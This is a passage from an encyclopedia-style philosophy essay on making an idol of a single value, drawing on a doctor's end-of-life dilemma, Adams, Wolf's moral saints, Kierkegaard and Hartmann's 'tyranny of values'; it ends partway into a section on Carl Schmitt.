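# Idolatry of a single value: how one overweighted good comes to subordinate the others

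## What it means to make an idol of one value

In ethics, idolatry of a value means giving a limited good an unconditional place in thought and motivation that it does not merit. The word first meant the worship of false gods, and theologians and philosophers have since extended it to devotion to such things as the nation, money or peace. The idolized value is often a real good, such as peace, loyalty, truth or a long life. The fault lies in ranking it so high that any other good gives way when the two conflict, however much of the other good is at stake.

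Making an idol of one value can look like moral seriousness to others, and it probably feels that way to the person doing it. People tend to admire someone who won't compromise on what matters most. The problem is therefore easier to see in a case where the favored value is indisputably good and the harm from favoring it is obvious.

### A doctor's choice

Imagine a doctor who believes that prolonging life outranks everything else. Her patient is near the end of an incurable illness. He is too ill to decide for himself, he left no instructions, and his family has asked her to choose between two treatments. The first will keep him alive some days longer, but in pain and nausea that drugs can only partly relieve. With the second, he will die sooner but be comfortable and able to recognize the people at his bedside until then.

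The doctor knows all of this. She also believes that comfort matters, and she orders pain relief without hesitation whenever it won't shorten a patient's life. Here it would shorten this patient's life, so she sees the first treatment as the only possible choice. She would choose it even if it added only a single day or the pain were much worse.

Malice is the least plausible of the familiar explanations for the doctor's choice, because she wishes the patient did not have to suffer. She is not indifferent either, since she relieves pain when doing so requires no sacrifice of anything else she values.

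The doctor thinks the first treatment is better and acts on that judgment, so hers is not a case of weakness of will, though that looks closer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) describes weakness of will as knowingly choosing a less good option over a better one, and reports the philosopher David Wiggins's suggestion that some aspect of the worse option has "charmed" the person who chooses it. More self-control would only make the doctor follow her own judgment more consistently.

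Factual error doesn't explain this doctor's choice, because the prognosis is already right and a more exact one would not change the choice. If a doctor chose the harsher treatment because she underestimated the pain, a colleague could correct her with a better prognosis. Real cases are seldom this clear. Someone who ranks life above everything may also come to misjudge how much a patient suffers, but that is a separate mistake, and the ranking can be wrong without it.

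### Rejecting a good, overweighting its rival, subordinating it

A few terms from value theory, the philosophical study of what is good and how goods compare, help describe more exactly what the doctor does. Something has final value when it is valuable for its own sake, and instrumental value when it is valuable for what it brings about. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) separates final value from intrinsic value, which depends only on a thing's internal properties. A keepsake, for example, might have final value because of who once owned it, which is not an internal property of the object.

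Comfort plausibly has both instrumental and intrinsic value. A rested patient may live longer, and it is also better in itself not to be in pain. A doctor who saw only the instrumental value would see no harm in pain during a patient's last days unless it shortened them. The doctor in the example, however, grants that the pain is bad in itself.

A value conflict arises when no available option is best for every good at stake. Choosing then involves a trade-off, which means accepting less of one good to get more of another. The weight of a good is how much it counts when someone decides whether a trade-off is worth making. Weighing goods does not require a common unit. Bernard Williams, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observed that people weigh aesthetic considerations against economic ones without treating both as examples of some third thing. Value pluralism is the view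 that there are several basic values that do not reduce to one, while value monism is the view that there is one basic value from which all others get their worth.

A doctor can put length of life ahead of comfort in three ways. A doctor who rejects comfort denies that it has any value. One who overweights length of life gives it more weight than it merits, though still a finite amount. One who subordinates comfort grants that it matters but gives it no weight when it conflicts with length of life.

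The differences show up when the circumstances change. Suppose that the two treatments promised the same length of life and differed only in comfort. A doctor who rejected comfort would have no reason to prefer either. One who overweighted life would choose the gentler treatment, and so would one who subordinated comfort, and nobody watching could tell these two apart. (Philosophers model the second doctor's ranking as lexical priority, in which the lower value counts only when options tie on the higher one.)

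Suppose the harsher treatment gives the patient some extra time. A doctor who overweights life will accept more pain for a little time than she should, but she will stop when the pain becomes too great or the gain too small. A doctor who subordinates comfort to life will accept any amount of pain for any gain in time. The two will still prescribe the same treatment in many ordinary cases, so we can tell them apart only by asking what each would do if the extra time shrank to almost nothing and the pain grew.

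So a doctor's sincere statement that comfort matters is very little evidence that she hasn't made an idol of another value. She can say it truthfully even if she always subordinates comfort to that value, since she relieves pain when the two don't conflict. Regret is little evidence either. Michael Stocker and Williams have argued that a person can reasonably regret what she gave up even when she chose rightly, because the better option doesn't replace the particular thing that was lost. The doctor may well feel this regret at the bedside and still sacrifice comfort every time it conflicts with the other value.

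The distinction also means that a critic has to show the doctor that comfort should sometimes take priority over preserving life. She already agrees that pain is bad, and she gives it no weight when relieving it conflicts with preserving life, so arguing that she gives it slightly too little would misdescribe her view. Even then, subordinating one good to another is idolatry only if the favored good does not deserve its priority. Someone might hold that a few goods do deserve strict priority over certain others, and that view needs an answer on its merits.

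### From false gods to absolute values

The Bible has no single word for idolatry. Alon Goshen-Gottstein's introduction to the collection *Idolatry: A Contemporary Jewish Conversation* explains that the biblical phrase is "other gods". The rabbis later spoke of *avodah zarah*, foreign worship, which translators rendered as the worship of idols. The original offense need not have involved a false belief. Alegría, in *'Idolatry' by Moshe Halbertal & Avishai Margalit*, points to Leviticus, where Aaron's sons die on the spot for offering "strange fire" to the right God in the wrong way.

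Halbertal and Margalit's *Idolatry* (1992), the standard philosophical history of the idea, finds that the meaning of the charge of idolatry shifted several times. According to a 1994 review in The New York Review of Books, the book begins with the biblical picture of idolatry as betrayal, in which Israel is God's wife and commits adultery by worshipping another god. For Maimonides, the twelfth-century Jewish philosopher, God is abstract and beyond description, so idolatry becomes above all a great error, and the sin lies mainly in alien beliefs rather than alien rituals. Thinkers of the secular Enlightenment then turned the accusation on religion itself. Later critics aimed it at ideologies, and by then even ordinary things could count as idols. "Absolute value can be conferred upon many things", Halbertal and Margalit write, and their examples include the state, persons, goals and even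 a football team.

This last sense is the one that matters for ethics, although it only loosely fits the idolatry of a single value. The two authors also count "race" and "blood and earth" among the idols of ideology, and it is doubtful that these are real goods. A person who gives everything for racial purity is wrong about what is worth having as well as how high to rank it. Francis Bacon's seventeenth-century "idols" are different again. Fortis (2023), in *The "Idolatry" Paradigm*, calls them deep-rooted false notions that people accept uncritically, so they are faults of reasoning that involve no particular devotion. Fortis finds a closer relative in the philosopher Emil Fackenheim, who proposed in 1973 that ancient and modern idolatry share one mistake, the literal identification of the finite with the infinite. Someone who idolizes a value similarly treats a limited good as though it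 had no limits.

The idea that the idol is usually a good thing is much older than any of this. My Jewish Learning's *Avodah Zarah 54* reproduces an exchange from the Mishnah, the early rabbinic law code, in which gentiles in Rome ask the Jewish sages why God does not do away with idol worship. The sages reply that people worship the sun, the moon and the stars, and ask whether God should destroy the world because of fools. My Jewish Learning's *Worshipping Peace* (1971), an essay against pacifism, retells a version of the story and applies its lesson to values. It argues that life, freedom and truth all rank high but none is absolute, since a mother would die in her child's place, an orderly society requires giving up some liberty, and people tell white lies to get along. The essay also cites a saying of Rabbi Menahem Mendel of Kotzk that even a divine commandment can become an idol.

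Christian writers have widened the word in much the same way. The *Catechism of the Catholic Church* extends idolatry to power, pleasure, race, ancestors, the state and money. On the University of Notre Dame's site Contending Modernities, the Catholic theologian William Cavanaugh, who wrote *The Uses of Idolatry* (2024), traces one line of influence from Karl Marx to Pope Francis. Marx likened capital to Moloch, the Canaanite god who demanded child sacrifice. In the 1970s and 1980s, the liberation theologians Hugo Assmann and Franz Hinkelammert adopted this language and argued that Latin America's problem was worship of the wrong god, capital, while Europe's was atheism. Francis learned this language from them.

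Cavanaugh's treatment of nationalism comes closest to the ethical pattern. He grants that nationalism appeals to something admirable in people and can bring out limited forms of virtue. But he objects, in a line from the Brethren in Christ Historical Society's review of his book, that it directs "lethal levels of devotion toward what is not God". On this view, the devotion itself may be good, and the harm comes from giving so much of it to a nation.

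### What the metaphor adds, and how it goes wrong

The language of weights and rankings would cover much of the same ground, but one reason to keep the religious word "idolatry" is that it draws attention to what people give up. In later work Halbertal defined idolatry as "the utmost sacrifice to a cause that is not worthy" of it, a phrase that appears in the Political Theology Network's *Religious Violence and the Logic of Sacrifice*. By this definition, even a good cause can become an idol if a person sacrifices more to it than it deserves.

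Another reason is that people rely on an idol for more than winning arguments. The American writer Frederick Buechner, in *Idolatry*, defines the practice as "ascribing absolute value to things of relative worth", and says that idolaters measure all other values by the favored one and look to it to justify their lives. A ranking of values captures none of this. If the doctor's sense of having lived well depends on never giving up a day of a patient's life, an argument about comfort threatens that sense as well as an opinion about treatment.

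The metaphor of idolatry only partly fits the ethical case. In the Bible, idolaters do wrong by sharing out devotion that belongs only to God, while in the ethical use, the wrong is giving exclusive devotion to a good that has no right to it. Theists also have a ready standard for what counts as limited. *Worshipping Peace* rests on the premise that only God is absolute, which implies that peace is not. Anyone who uses the metaphor without the theology needs another reason why a particular good does not deserve first place.

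The greater danger is that the word "idolatry" is so easily used as abuse. Goshen-Gottstein complains that contemporary Jewish thought uses the category mostly to invalidate other religions and their adherents. The New York Review of Books called the concept a weapon in holy wars, and its reviewer mainly criticized Halbertal and Margalit for not explaining how the supposed idolaters understood what they were doing. Halbertal and Margalit themselves concede that no Egyptian or Mesopotamian would have identified as a pagan. Cavanaugh's remedy is to direct the accusation at one's own side first. Contending Modernities describes his idolatry critique as "a form of self-critique", for which his book draws on Catholic sources.

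The essay against pacifism shows how easily a critic can allege idolatry without enough evidence. It criticizes a man who will sue for peace "regardless of the circumstances", whatever happens to justice and freedom, which is a fair description of subordinating other values to peace. But it also warns of children who grow up believing that peace is the only value worth living for, which means rejecting other values altogether. A pacifist may hold neither view. Some refuse to fight because they think killing is wrong, a belief about what one may do to people and not about how much peace is worth. Others have concluded that wars nearly always do more harm than they prevent, and are making a trade-off, perhaps a mistaken one. To call any of them idolaters, a critic would need to show both that they put peace first whenever values conflict and that they are wrong to do so.

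The doctor's critics can make the same mistake with a different good. *Bright and Dark Idols*, a Christian essay on good things that turn into idols, lists comfort alongside long life and health. A colleague who would not let any patient suffer an hour's pain, even to gain a year of life that the patient would have enjoyed, would be making an idol of comfort.

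## Devotion that leaves no room for other goods

Philosophers from Augustine to Robert Adams have looked for the fault of idolatry in what a person lives for and how their motives are organized, which a ranking of values doesn't show. On their account, someone can make an idol of a good without ever facing a hard choice about it.

### Augustine on using and enjoying

Augustine, a bishop and theologian writing around 400, thought of virtue as love in its proper order. He held that the things people love are mostly good, since God made them, and that the usual mistake is to love them in the wrong way. His clearest rule for ordering loves comes from *On Christian Doctrine*, which Adams discusses at length in *The Problem of Total Devotion* (1986). Augustine wrote that to enjoy something is to cling to it with love for its own sake, and to use it is to treat it as a means of getting what one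 loves. His rule is that people should enjoy only God and use everything else, including one another.

Augustine compares human beings to exiles on their way home. They need transport and provisions, but they may come to enjoy the trip so much that they no longer want to arrive. Adams traces this picture to Augustine's belief that people long for an infinite satisfaction, which nothing finite can provide. Augustine counts it as idolatry to look for that satisfaction in a career, a marriage or a child.

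Adams takes the danger of idolatry seriously but rejects Augustine's remedy. Under Augustine's rule, someone choosing between equally healthy strawberries and apples at the same price may not pick the strawberries just because she prefers the taste, since she would then be enjoying them for their own sake. The rule does more damage to love of one's neighbor. Adams argues that a man who wants his neighbor to do well only because this will help him to enjoy God doesn't love the neighbor, any more than he loves a car he values only for transport and resale. Augustine's rule keeps other goods from becoming idols by denying that they have final value. A person who followed it strictly would value friendship only as a means, much as a miser does.

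### What belongs at the center

In *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999), Adams keeps the idea that one good deserves first place in a person's motives but drops the claim that all the others are means to it. His theory starts by identifying God with the Good and holds that other things are excellent insofar as they resemble God (Adams, 2002, *Precis of Finite and Infinite Goods*). He uses "excellence" for the goodness of whatever is worthy of love or admiration, so a friend or a sonata can have it, while the usefulness of a bus timetable is a different kind of value.

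Adams thinks that being for good things, which includes loving them and standing up for them when one can do nothing else, is even more central to ethics than doing what is right. Ideally, in his view, a person's other motives would fit together around love of the Good. Dolin (2022), in *Epistemic Idolatry and Intellectual Vice*, explains why Adams reserves this place for the Good alone. Someone whose motives center on the Good can love every good thing for its own sake, because each one reflects the excellence of the Good. If her motives center on love of art, she will care only, or almost only, about art and whatever is connected with it, because many goods have no artistic excellence to reflect. Loving art less intensely would not solve this problem, because art would still be too narrow a center.

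This is a more specific fault than bad priorities. Dolin points out that loving a car more than one's friends is bad but isn't necessarily idolatrous, since the person may not organize anything else in their life around the car. Adams doesn't ask anyone to care about all goods equally. People have limited time and attention, and he thinks each of us may see certain goods as particularly ours to love. But he does ask each person to be for other goods, at least in principle. A painter need not take up running, but if she holds athletic excellence in contempt, her love of the Good is incomplete. Adams says that if one limited good is the only thing she is for, she has "surely" made an idol of it.

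A central devotion also has to organize a person's other loves without turning them into means. In *Responses*, a set of replies to critics of the book, Adams (2002) describes three ways it can do this. A person can want to be someone who loves what she loves, be generally disposed to value good things for their own sake, and be for the good in general. None of these requires her to think about God while she listens to a sonata.

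A limited good can wrongly become the center of a person's life in two ways, which Adams calls excessive absorption and excessive need or attachment. In excessive absorption, devotion to one good crowds out others that have a claim on her. In excessive need or attachment, losing or lacking one good destroys her motivation to pursue any others.

### Three versions of Gauguin

Bernard Williams wrote about a partly fictional Paul Gauguin, the French painter, who leaves his wife and children to pursue his art in Tahiti, although leaving them pains him. Adams imagines a similar painter whose absorption in art makes it "virtually certain" that he will abandon his family. Adams criticizes the motive that led to the departure, so the painter was already an idolater before he left, and would have been one even if he had been unable to leave.

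Dolin describes a second Gauguin, who loses the ability to paint and feels that his life has lost its meaning. Adams disagrees here with Williams, who held that some of our projects play a "ground" role. They matter so much that if we lost all or most of them, life would have no meaning for us and we might as well have died. On Williams's view, this Gauguin may be right to feel as he does. Adams thinks the feeling shows that he has made an idol of painting. He believes we have reason to want a different disposition, that of facing "an immeasurable ocean of actual and potential good", and therefore to want to have no ground projects at all.

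Williams's and Adams's views are closer than they look. Williams was talking about the loss of all or most of a person's projects, and the painter has lost one. If he still has children who need him and can't bring himself to care, Williams's remark doesn't obviously excuse him. The remark fits better if painting was nearly all he had, but then Adams could ask how he came to have so little else.

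It remains disputed whether a person who has lost almost everything he lived for still has reason to go on living. Adams can point to all the goods that are left. A defender of Williams could answer that these are not yet reasons for this man to live, since other people's children and other people's music may be excellent without mattering to him. Adams's view that some goods are particularly ours to love gives this answer some force. Adams's criticism is also not meant for everyone in despair, and Dolin explicitly sets aside debilitating depression when presenting it.

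The third Gauguin, also Dolin's, is devoted to art without idolizing it. He stays with his family, although his passion for painting sometimes makes him neglect them, and some of that neglect may be wrong. When he can no longer paint, his grief sometimes makes him worse company at home, but he does not let his love for his family die. Adams says that a love is not idolatrous merely because it is intense enough to tempt a person into occasional wrongdoing. An outsider who saw only one bad week in the studio couldn't tell this man from the painter who is sure to leave his family.

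Adams argued in 1986 that a person need not love an idol more than anything else, and may not love it at all. Someone who organizes his life around pleasing his boss has made an idol of a man he may dislike. Idolatry may also continue after a person gives up the idol. In *Fear and Trembling* (1843), the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard describes a "knight of infinite resignation", who concentrates all the meaning of his life in love for one person and then renounces her for God's sake. Adams reads the knight as still idolatrous, because his passion, kept young and safe from the banalities of marriage, still crowds out his interest in other things.

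Kierkegaard's contrasting figure is the knight of faith. Adams (1990) writes in *The Knight of Faith* that this knight must renounce the loved object and gladly accept it at the same time. In *The Aesthetic as Mirror of Faith in Kierkegaard's Fear and Trembling*, Schönbaumsfeld considers the relation between faith and resignation in *Fear and Trembling* one of the most intractable questions in Kierkegaard scholarship.

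So the motives that Adams criticizes and the strict ranking in the example of the doctor can each occur without the other. The doctor might put length of life ahead of comfort for every patient and still love her garden, her choir and her three children. Her principle is mistaken, but it isn't obvious that prolonging life is at the center of her motives. Adams's account better fits a colleague who always gives comfort its due weight but feels worthless from the day he retires, because nothing but saving lives ever made him feel that he mattered.

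### Idols in the search for truth

Dolin applies the same structure to inquiry. He puts Truth in the place of God, and by Truth he means a deep, comprehensive and explanatory grasp of significant matters. A piece of knowledge, a method or an expert is valuable to the extent that it contributes to Truth. Epistemic idolatry is giving one of them the devotion that belongs only to Truth.

His main example is Martin Arrowsmith, the hero of Sinclair Lewis's novel about a bacteriologist, who ends by leaving his wife and child for uninterrupted experiments in a laboratory in the woods. That resembles Gauguin, but it may be only a moral failing. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski has argued that an excessive appetite for knowledge is never an intellectual defect, because it takes nothing away from intellectual goods. Dolin replies that Arrowsmith's obsession does take something away. He fails to notice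 that he has hurt the people closest to him. He looks up from his work and is surprised that it is spring, and he is "a little dazed" when America enters the war. His wife tells him that because he has started on "one tiny branch of mental activity" he thinks there is nothing else in the world. (The German philosopher Nicolai Hartmann described a similar narrowing in people's judgments of value.)

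Thinkers can also need an authority or a method too much. Demea, a character in David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, will barely speak without the support of philosophers he admires, and he refuses to take an argument seriously because none of them ever made it. A scholar who needs formal rigor may ignore novels, poetry and Kierkegaard for a similar reason. Dolin contrasts these cases with Arrowsmith's. Obsession with bacteriology probably doesn't make anyone worse at it, whereas devotion to one authority or method is likely to produce bad thinking within the subject itself.

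Dolin wants to criticize Arrowsmith without criticizing specialists, on whom any community of inquirers depends. He argues that even a specialist should attend to major political events and the feelings of people close to him, because these truths "claim" him. But he deliberately leaves the notion of a claim intuitive. Without an account of which truths have a claim on whom, a critic could accuse almost any hardworking scientist of idolatry, and the scientist would have no way to answer. The original theory has the same gap, but it is easier to overlook because nobody doubts that Gauguin's children had a claim on him.

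### Morality as the idol

Wolf (1982), in *Moral Saints*, argues that even morality cannot safely take the center of a life. She defines a moral saint as someone whose every action is as morally good as possible, and whose life is therefore dominated by a commitment to the welfare of others. A person who spends all his time feeding the hungry and raising money for Oxfam has no time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve his backhand. None of these is essential to a good life, but a life with no such pursuits seems to Wolf "strangely barren".

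Wolf considers the reply that any dominant passion crowds out other interests, since an Olympic swimmer also gives up a great deal. But the swimmer puts her passion first because it is stronger than her other desires, and she can regard what she gives up as part of a choice she made. The desire to be as morally good as possible is apt to be a higher desire as well as a stronger one. Wolf says that it "subsumes or demotes" the rest, so sacrificing them looks like an imperative. If the saint turns out to be good at golf, he can welcome this as a happy accident that may secure a donation to Oxfam, but he can't encourage the talent for its own sake.

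Wolf describes two kinds of saint. The Rational Saint still wants ordinary pleasures but denies himself, as the doctor wishes she could spare her patient but doesn't. The Loving Saint finds his happiness in other people's and gladly gives up a fishing trip or a stereo. Wolf doubts that he ever loved these things, since he can part with them so easily. Her doubt also raises a problem for Adams, who wants people to love particular goods passionately and still be able to turn to others when they lose them. Such love may not be very deep. The best answer available is the third Gauguin, who grieves badly and keeps loving his family.

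Wolf argues that the moral saint is unattractive because he lacks some good qualities that we ought to admire, and not only because he makes the rest of us feel inadequate. In *On the Moral Saint (Column 240)*, the Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham objects that even if learning and creativity deserve admiration, he sees no reason to rank a selfish scholar above a man who is ignorant because he has given his life to helping people. Wolf can accept much of this, since she agrees that Mother Teresa is morally better than Katharine Hepburn. But she claims that Hepburn may be just as good a model, because being morally better isn't always better overall.

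Adams (1984), in *Saints*, replies that actual saints are nothing like Wolf's. Francis of Assisi was eccentric and joyful, and Albert Schweitzer kept a piano at his mission in Africa and played it before he realized that this would help him raise money. Wolf's saint faces unlimited needs with limited means, so he never has time for anything unnecessary. Adams thinks religious saints believe that goodness comes from a boundless source, so they can spend an afternoon on something unimportant.

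But Adams agrees with Wolf that morality, understood as concern for the good of others, is too narrow for maximal devotion. "We ought not to make a religion of morality," he writes, and he calls such devotion idolatry from a religious point of view. They part over what to do about it. For Adams, the devotion should go to God, whose interests include beauty and intellectual achievement as well as justice, so that a Bach or an Aquinas could also be a saint. Wolf denies that our values form a hierarchy with morality at the top, and she is pessimistic about finding any other theory that would tell us how moral to be. If she is right, the moral saint's mistake was to give any one value that much authority. (Wolf also calls him a "moral fanatic", though accounts of fanaticism such as Paul Katsafanas's involve more than this.)

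### Whether the account needs God

Wolf and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum both wondered how much of Adams's theory depends on his theology. Nussbaum agreed with so many of his ethical judgments that she suspected they depended less on God than he thought. Adams replies that God's main role is to explain what goodness is, and that people of every faith and of none can usually recognize good things without this explanation. If so, they can presumably also recognize an idol. Adams also thought well of at least one rival theory that does without God. *Anti-Consequentialism and the Transcendence of the Good* (Adams, 2003) credits Richard Boyd with the most plausible and promising version of naturalist moral realism, the view that moral facts are part of the natural world.

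The case of Gauguin suggests why a particular good doesn't deserve first place. There are many goods, art includes only some of them, and a person whose motives all revolve around art will be unresponsive to the rest. This argument doesn't mention God, but it leaves open what should be central instead. Dolin offers his account of inquiry to theists and non-theists alike, but he settles what should be central by assuming that one intellectual good sets the standard for all the others, which he admits is controversial among epistemologists. A value pluralist can't make the same assumption about life as a whole. She could say that a general readiness to respond to whatever is good should be central, or agree with Wolf that no value should be.

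Excessive need is harder to translate into secular terms. Adams doesn't object to complete dependence if it is on God. He compares the believer to a small child, citing evidence that children between one and three are more absorbed in their toys when their mother is in the room. Security in one relationship frees attention for everything else, and he thinks trust in God can do this for an adult. Without God, a person could lose any good she depended on in this way. So the secular version has to be that nothing merits such dependence, which is bleaker advice and perhaps advice that few people could follow.

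### Abraham and the priority of God

The other objection is that devotion to God subordinates other goods just as an idol does. Adams himself says that putting God first involves "the most stringent of loyalties", which a person will not go against for any other desire or loyalty. That seems to place what God wants above every other good, including a neighbor's welfare.

Part of Adams's answer is that God doesn't normally compete with other goods. Two friends at a concert can enjoy the music and each other's company, each for its own sake, and each pleasure increases the other. Adams thinks a believer can enjoy God in enjoying friends or autumn leaves in much the same way. He adds that someone who wanted to enjoy God only in private communion, apart from all created things, would make "a sort of idol" of that experience.

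Devotion to God and other goods don't always go together. In the Book of Genesis, God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac, a story Kierkegaard made the subject of *Fear and Trembling*. According to Whittaker's *The Suspension of The Ethical in Fear and Trembling*, Kierkegaard seems to imply that a believer's ordinary moral duties yield to an absolute duty to God. He calls this a "teleological suspension of the ethical". On this reading, nothing about Isaac could have changed what Abraham had to do. But if faith cannot make it holy to be willing to murder one's son, Kierkegaard holds, then Abraham deserves the same condemnation as anyone else.

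Adams first asks whether Abraham could reasonably believe that the command came from God. In his reply to the philosopher Philip Quinn, he holds that moral obligation consists in the commands of a loving God, so nothing God commands can be wrong. But human beliefs about what God commands may be mistaken, and Adams considers it idolatry to treat them as God's own judgments. He thinks people have to test a supposed revelation against their best sense of what is good, and he concludes that a command to kill one's son as a sacrifice, in the case as he conceives it, fails the test. Quinn thought Adams should be more open to the possibility that such a command is genuine, since a God beyond our understanding might well issue some commands that shock us. Adams grants that genuine commands can be disturbing, but he replies that a prophet who calls for human sacrifice may be mistaken, just as we may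 be in opposing one.

This changes how much other goods count. Isaac's life is now evidence about what God wants, strong enough to defeat the apparent command, which is an influence a subordinated good would not have. But devotion to God still takes priority. Adams accepts that his theory seems to imply an obligation to obey if a loving God really did command the sacrifice, and he thinks it wisest not to decide in advance what a believer who was certain of this should do. Isaac's safety depends on his father's moral judgment, so he would be much less safe if his father distrusted that judgment.

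Less dramatic cases may be more troubling, because they actually happen. Nussbaum objected to Adams's admiration for Gandhi, who treated his wife and children badly. Adams agrees that this treatment deserves severe censure but still counts Gandhi as a saint, because he thinks saints reveal some aspect of the divine goodness and are often one-sided. To the family, though, a neglectful saint may be hard to distinguish from a neglectful painter. Adams could say that something narrower than God, such as an ascetic ideal, crowded out his family, and sometimes that will be true. But if he said this every time devotion to God did harm, no case could count against his claim that God alone belongs at the center.

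Moshe Halbertal's *On Sacrifice* (2012) focuses on what a believer gives up and whether the cause deserves it, rather than on his motives. By that standard, a father who kills his son to obey a command God never gave may well be an idolater, even if he sincerely meant to put God first.

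## How one value crowds others out of a person's judgment

Adams describes how putting one limited good at the center of their lives affects people's motives, while the German philosopher Nicolai Hartmann (1882–1950) described how it affects their judgment. In his *Ethics* (1926), he argued that someone dominated by one value tends to stop feeling that other things matter, and he called this the tyranny of values. The doctor who puts length of life above comfort still feels how bad her patient's pain is, but she would become a clear case of this tyranny if, after years of such choices, the pain no longer seemed to her to count against them.

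### Hartmann's tyranny of values

Hartmann thought that people discover values rather than invent them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicolai Hartmann*, he looked in ethics, as elsewhere, for a stable core among things that vary with culture and period. He thought each person or culture notices only some values, so a person's feeling for values can be too narrow even when nothing is wrong with the values themselves.

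Hartmann writes that every value, once it has gained power over a person, tends to become "sole tyrant of the whole human ethos", at the expense even of values that aren't opposed to it. He attributes this tendency to values as forces in human feeling, not to values as such. It consists in crowding other values out of a person's emotional appraisal of things.

Honesty, for example, doesn't inherently conflict with gratitude. But someone preoccupied with honesty may open a present and think only about whether he is obliged to say he dislikes it. Gratitude doesn't occur to him, so he never weighs it against honesty.

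Hartmann saw the same narrowing in moral codes that stress one side of life, and in the intolerance that otherwise easygoing people show toward foreign customs. He saw it most clearly in individuals obsessed with a single value. The fanatic for justice lives by the motto *fiat justitia, pereat mundus* ("let justice be done though the world perish"). Such a person will have little room for mercy, since Hartmann thinks justice and love of one's neighbor are already partly opposed. But the fanatic also turns against all the other values that rank higher than justice.

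Love of one's neighbor can go wrong in the same way. It may become self-surrender and even self-torture in someone who has lost the healthy egoism that Hartmann considers necessary for life. Someone fanatical about truthfulness will betray a friend or his country for "an empty principle", and someone fanatical about fidelity will stay loyal to a person, party or cause he was wrong to choose, whatever the consequences.

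Hartmann's examples are sketches, and he offers no evidence of how often people end up like this. The self-torturing altruist harms mainly himself, so the pattern doesn't require an enemy or even a disagreement. The loyal party member shows how crowding out can keep a person from noticing a mistake. He could learn that he had picked the wrong party by seeing how it harms other things he ought to care about, but he no longer feels that they matter.

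### The danger line

Hartmann concludes that every moral value has a point at which it becomes dangerous, "not indeed in itself but for men". Beyond that point, its dominance in a person's consciousness is no longer good. The limit is on how far a value such as justice may fill a person's mind, not on how much justice there can be in the world.

He compares moral values with goods such as freedom and foresight, which benefit people only as far as they have the strength to bear them. Foresight, for instance, is unbearable to someone who can do nothing about what he foresees. With moral values, the limit arises instead because there are many of them, acting on one can mean violating another, and human consciousness is too narrow to keep them all in view. Someone who attends intensely to one will miss others that his actions affect.

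If a value becomes dangerous when it stops a person from noticing other things that matter, the point at which that happens depends on the situation. A judge may safely think about little but justice while deciding a case, but the same focus may be too narrow that evening when her children quarrel. A critic who thinks she has gone too far should be able to name something she has stopped noticing. Strong convictions and a willingness to make sacrifices for them aren't enough to show it.

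### Height and strength

Hartmann says that when two values lie far apart in rank, the higher one should take precedence. But later in the book he argues that values also differ in strength, which makes "always let the higher value prevail" too simple a rule.

Hartmann judges a value's height by how admirable it is to live up to it, and its strength by how bad it is to violate it. Higher values tend to be weaker, so the gravest wrongs are those against the lowest values. Refraining from theft earns little praise, but theft is a crime. Lying is not a crime, he says, but it stains a person's honor. Failing to love one's neighbor is morally poor but leaves one's honor intact. A person who can't make sacrifices for the future of humanity isn't even weak, and merely lacks greatness.

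Hartmann argues that people can realize the higher values only on the basis of the lower ones. A man who is hungry or in pain loses his sense for spiritual enjoyments, and when a community's legal order collapses, its cultural life goes too. Morality therefore requires people both to realize the higher values and to avoid violating the lower ones, and each requirement restricts the other. He calls this conflict between two seemingly valid principles the fundamental ethical antinomy, and he doesn't know whether human beings can ever resolve it. He considers a life perverted if it aims only at the highest values, and impoverished if it never gets beyond the lower ones. He thinks Nietzsche was right that love for distant generations is higher than love of one's neighbor, but wrong to suppose that people could have it without loving their neighbors.

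This explanation is incomplete, because Hartmann admits that the higher values depend on the lower ones in general but not in every case. A theft that pays for a symphony may leave the legal order intact. If the theft is still a serious wrong, as it presumably is, that must be because of what it does to the victim, not to the foundations of culture.

The distinction does help with the doctor. Hartmann writes that a threat to life is the gravest threat, but that mere life is not for that reason the highest good. Someone who knows how wrong it is to take a life may come to think that prolonging one is always best. And if life is a strong value because so much else depends on it, that gives her little reason to prolong it here. A few more days of pain and nausea would make hardly anything else possible for her patient, but relief would let him recognize the people at his bedside.

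Hartmann ranks justice low among the virtues but considers it very strong, meaning that it is very bad to violate. The fanatic for justice treats this low but strong value as the whole point of living, so he hasn't sacrificed lesser things to the highest value. Hartmann thought that a morality that goes no further than justice and self-control easily becomes pharisaical, because its followers put all their effort into guarding against wrongdoing.

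### Two values in one virtue

As a remedy, Hartmann proposes that people combine opposed values, and he takes Aristotle's virtues as his model. Aristotle placed each virtue between two vices, so that bravery lies between cowardice and foolhardiness. Hartmann argues that bravery is a high point in value and a middle course only as a description of conduct, so Aristotle's scheme is not advice to be moderately daring. Bravery combines boldness, which the coward lacks, with cool foresight, which the foolhardy man lacks, although language has only one name for the two together. Self-control likewise requires both strong feelings and command over them, since a person without passions has nothing worth controlling.

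Hartmann's analysis explains why half a virtue so easily passes for a whole one. Cowardice resembles prudence, and he says the Stoics confused self-control with an inability to feel. He thinks each half is tyrannical on its own and that the other half counterbalances it. He calls the combination a synthesis.

Hartmann would like to extend this to higher values. He imagines a sense of justice that is also loving, a love of one's neighbor that also considers people far away, and a pride that is also humble. But he can't say what these would be like in practice, and he admits some of them may not exist. People's sense of value keeps them searching for a synthesis, he says, but neither the search nor the ability to construct one in thought proves that one exists. He suspects purity and fullness of life can't be reconciled, perhaps because nobody can gain wide experience and keep their innocence.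 He also allows that a synthesis might bridge two opposed values without ending the opposition, much as boldness and caution still pull against each other in a brave person.

In many real conflicts, people can satisfy one value only by violating another. Hartmann asks them to look for a synthesis each time, even when a fully satisfying one is unlikely. If tyranny means no longer feeling the claims of other values, a person who feels both claims and reluctantly acts on one isn't subject to it. But the doctor also feels both claims, and she chooses length of life every time. A richer sense of value might keep her from growing callous, but it wouldn't by itself correct her ranking.

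### Carl Schmitt's version

Carl Schmitt, a jurist who had served the Nazi regime, borrowed Hartmann's phrase for his lecture "The Tyranny of Values," in which he blamed the tyranny on valuing itself. He gave the lecture at a private seminar in 1959, had about 200 copies printed in 1960, and published it with a new introduction in 1967.

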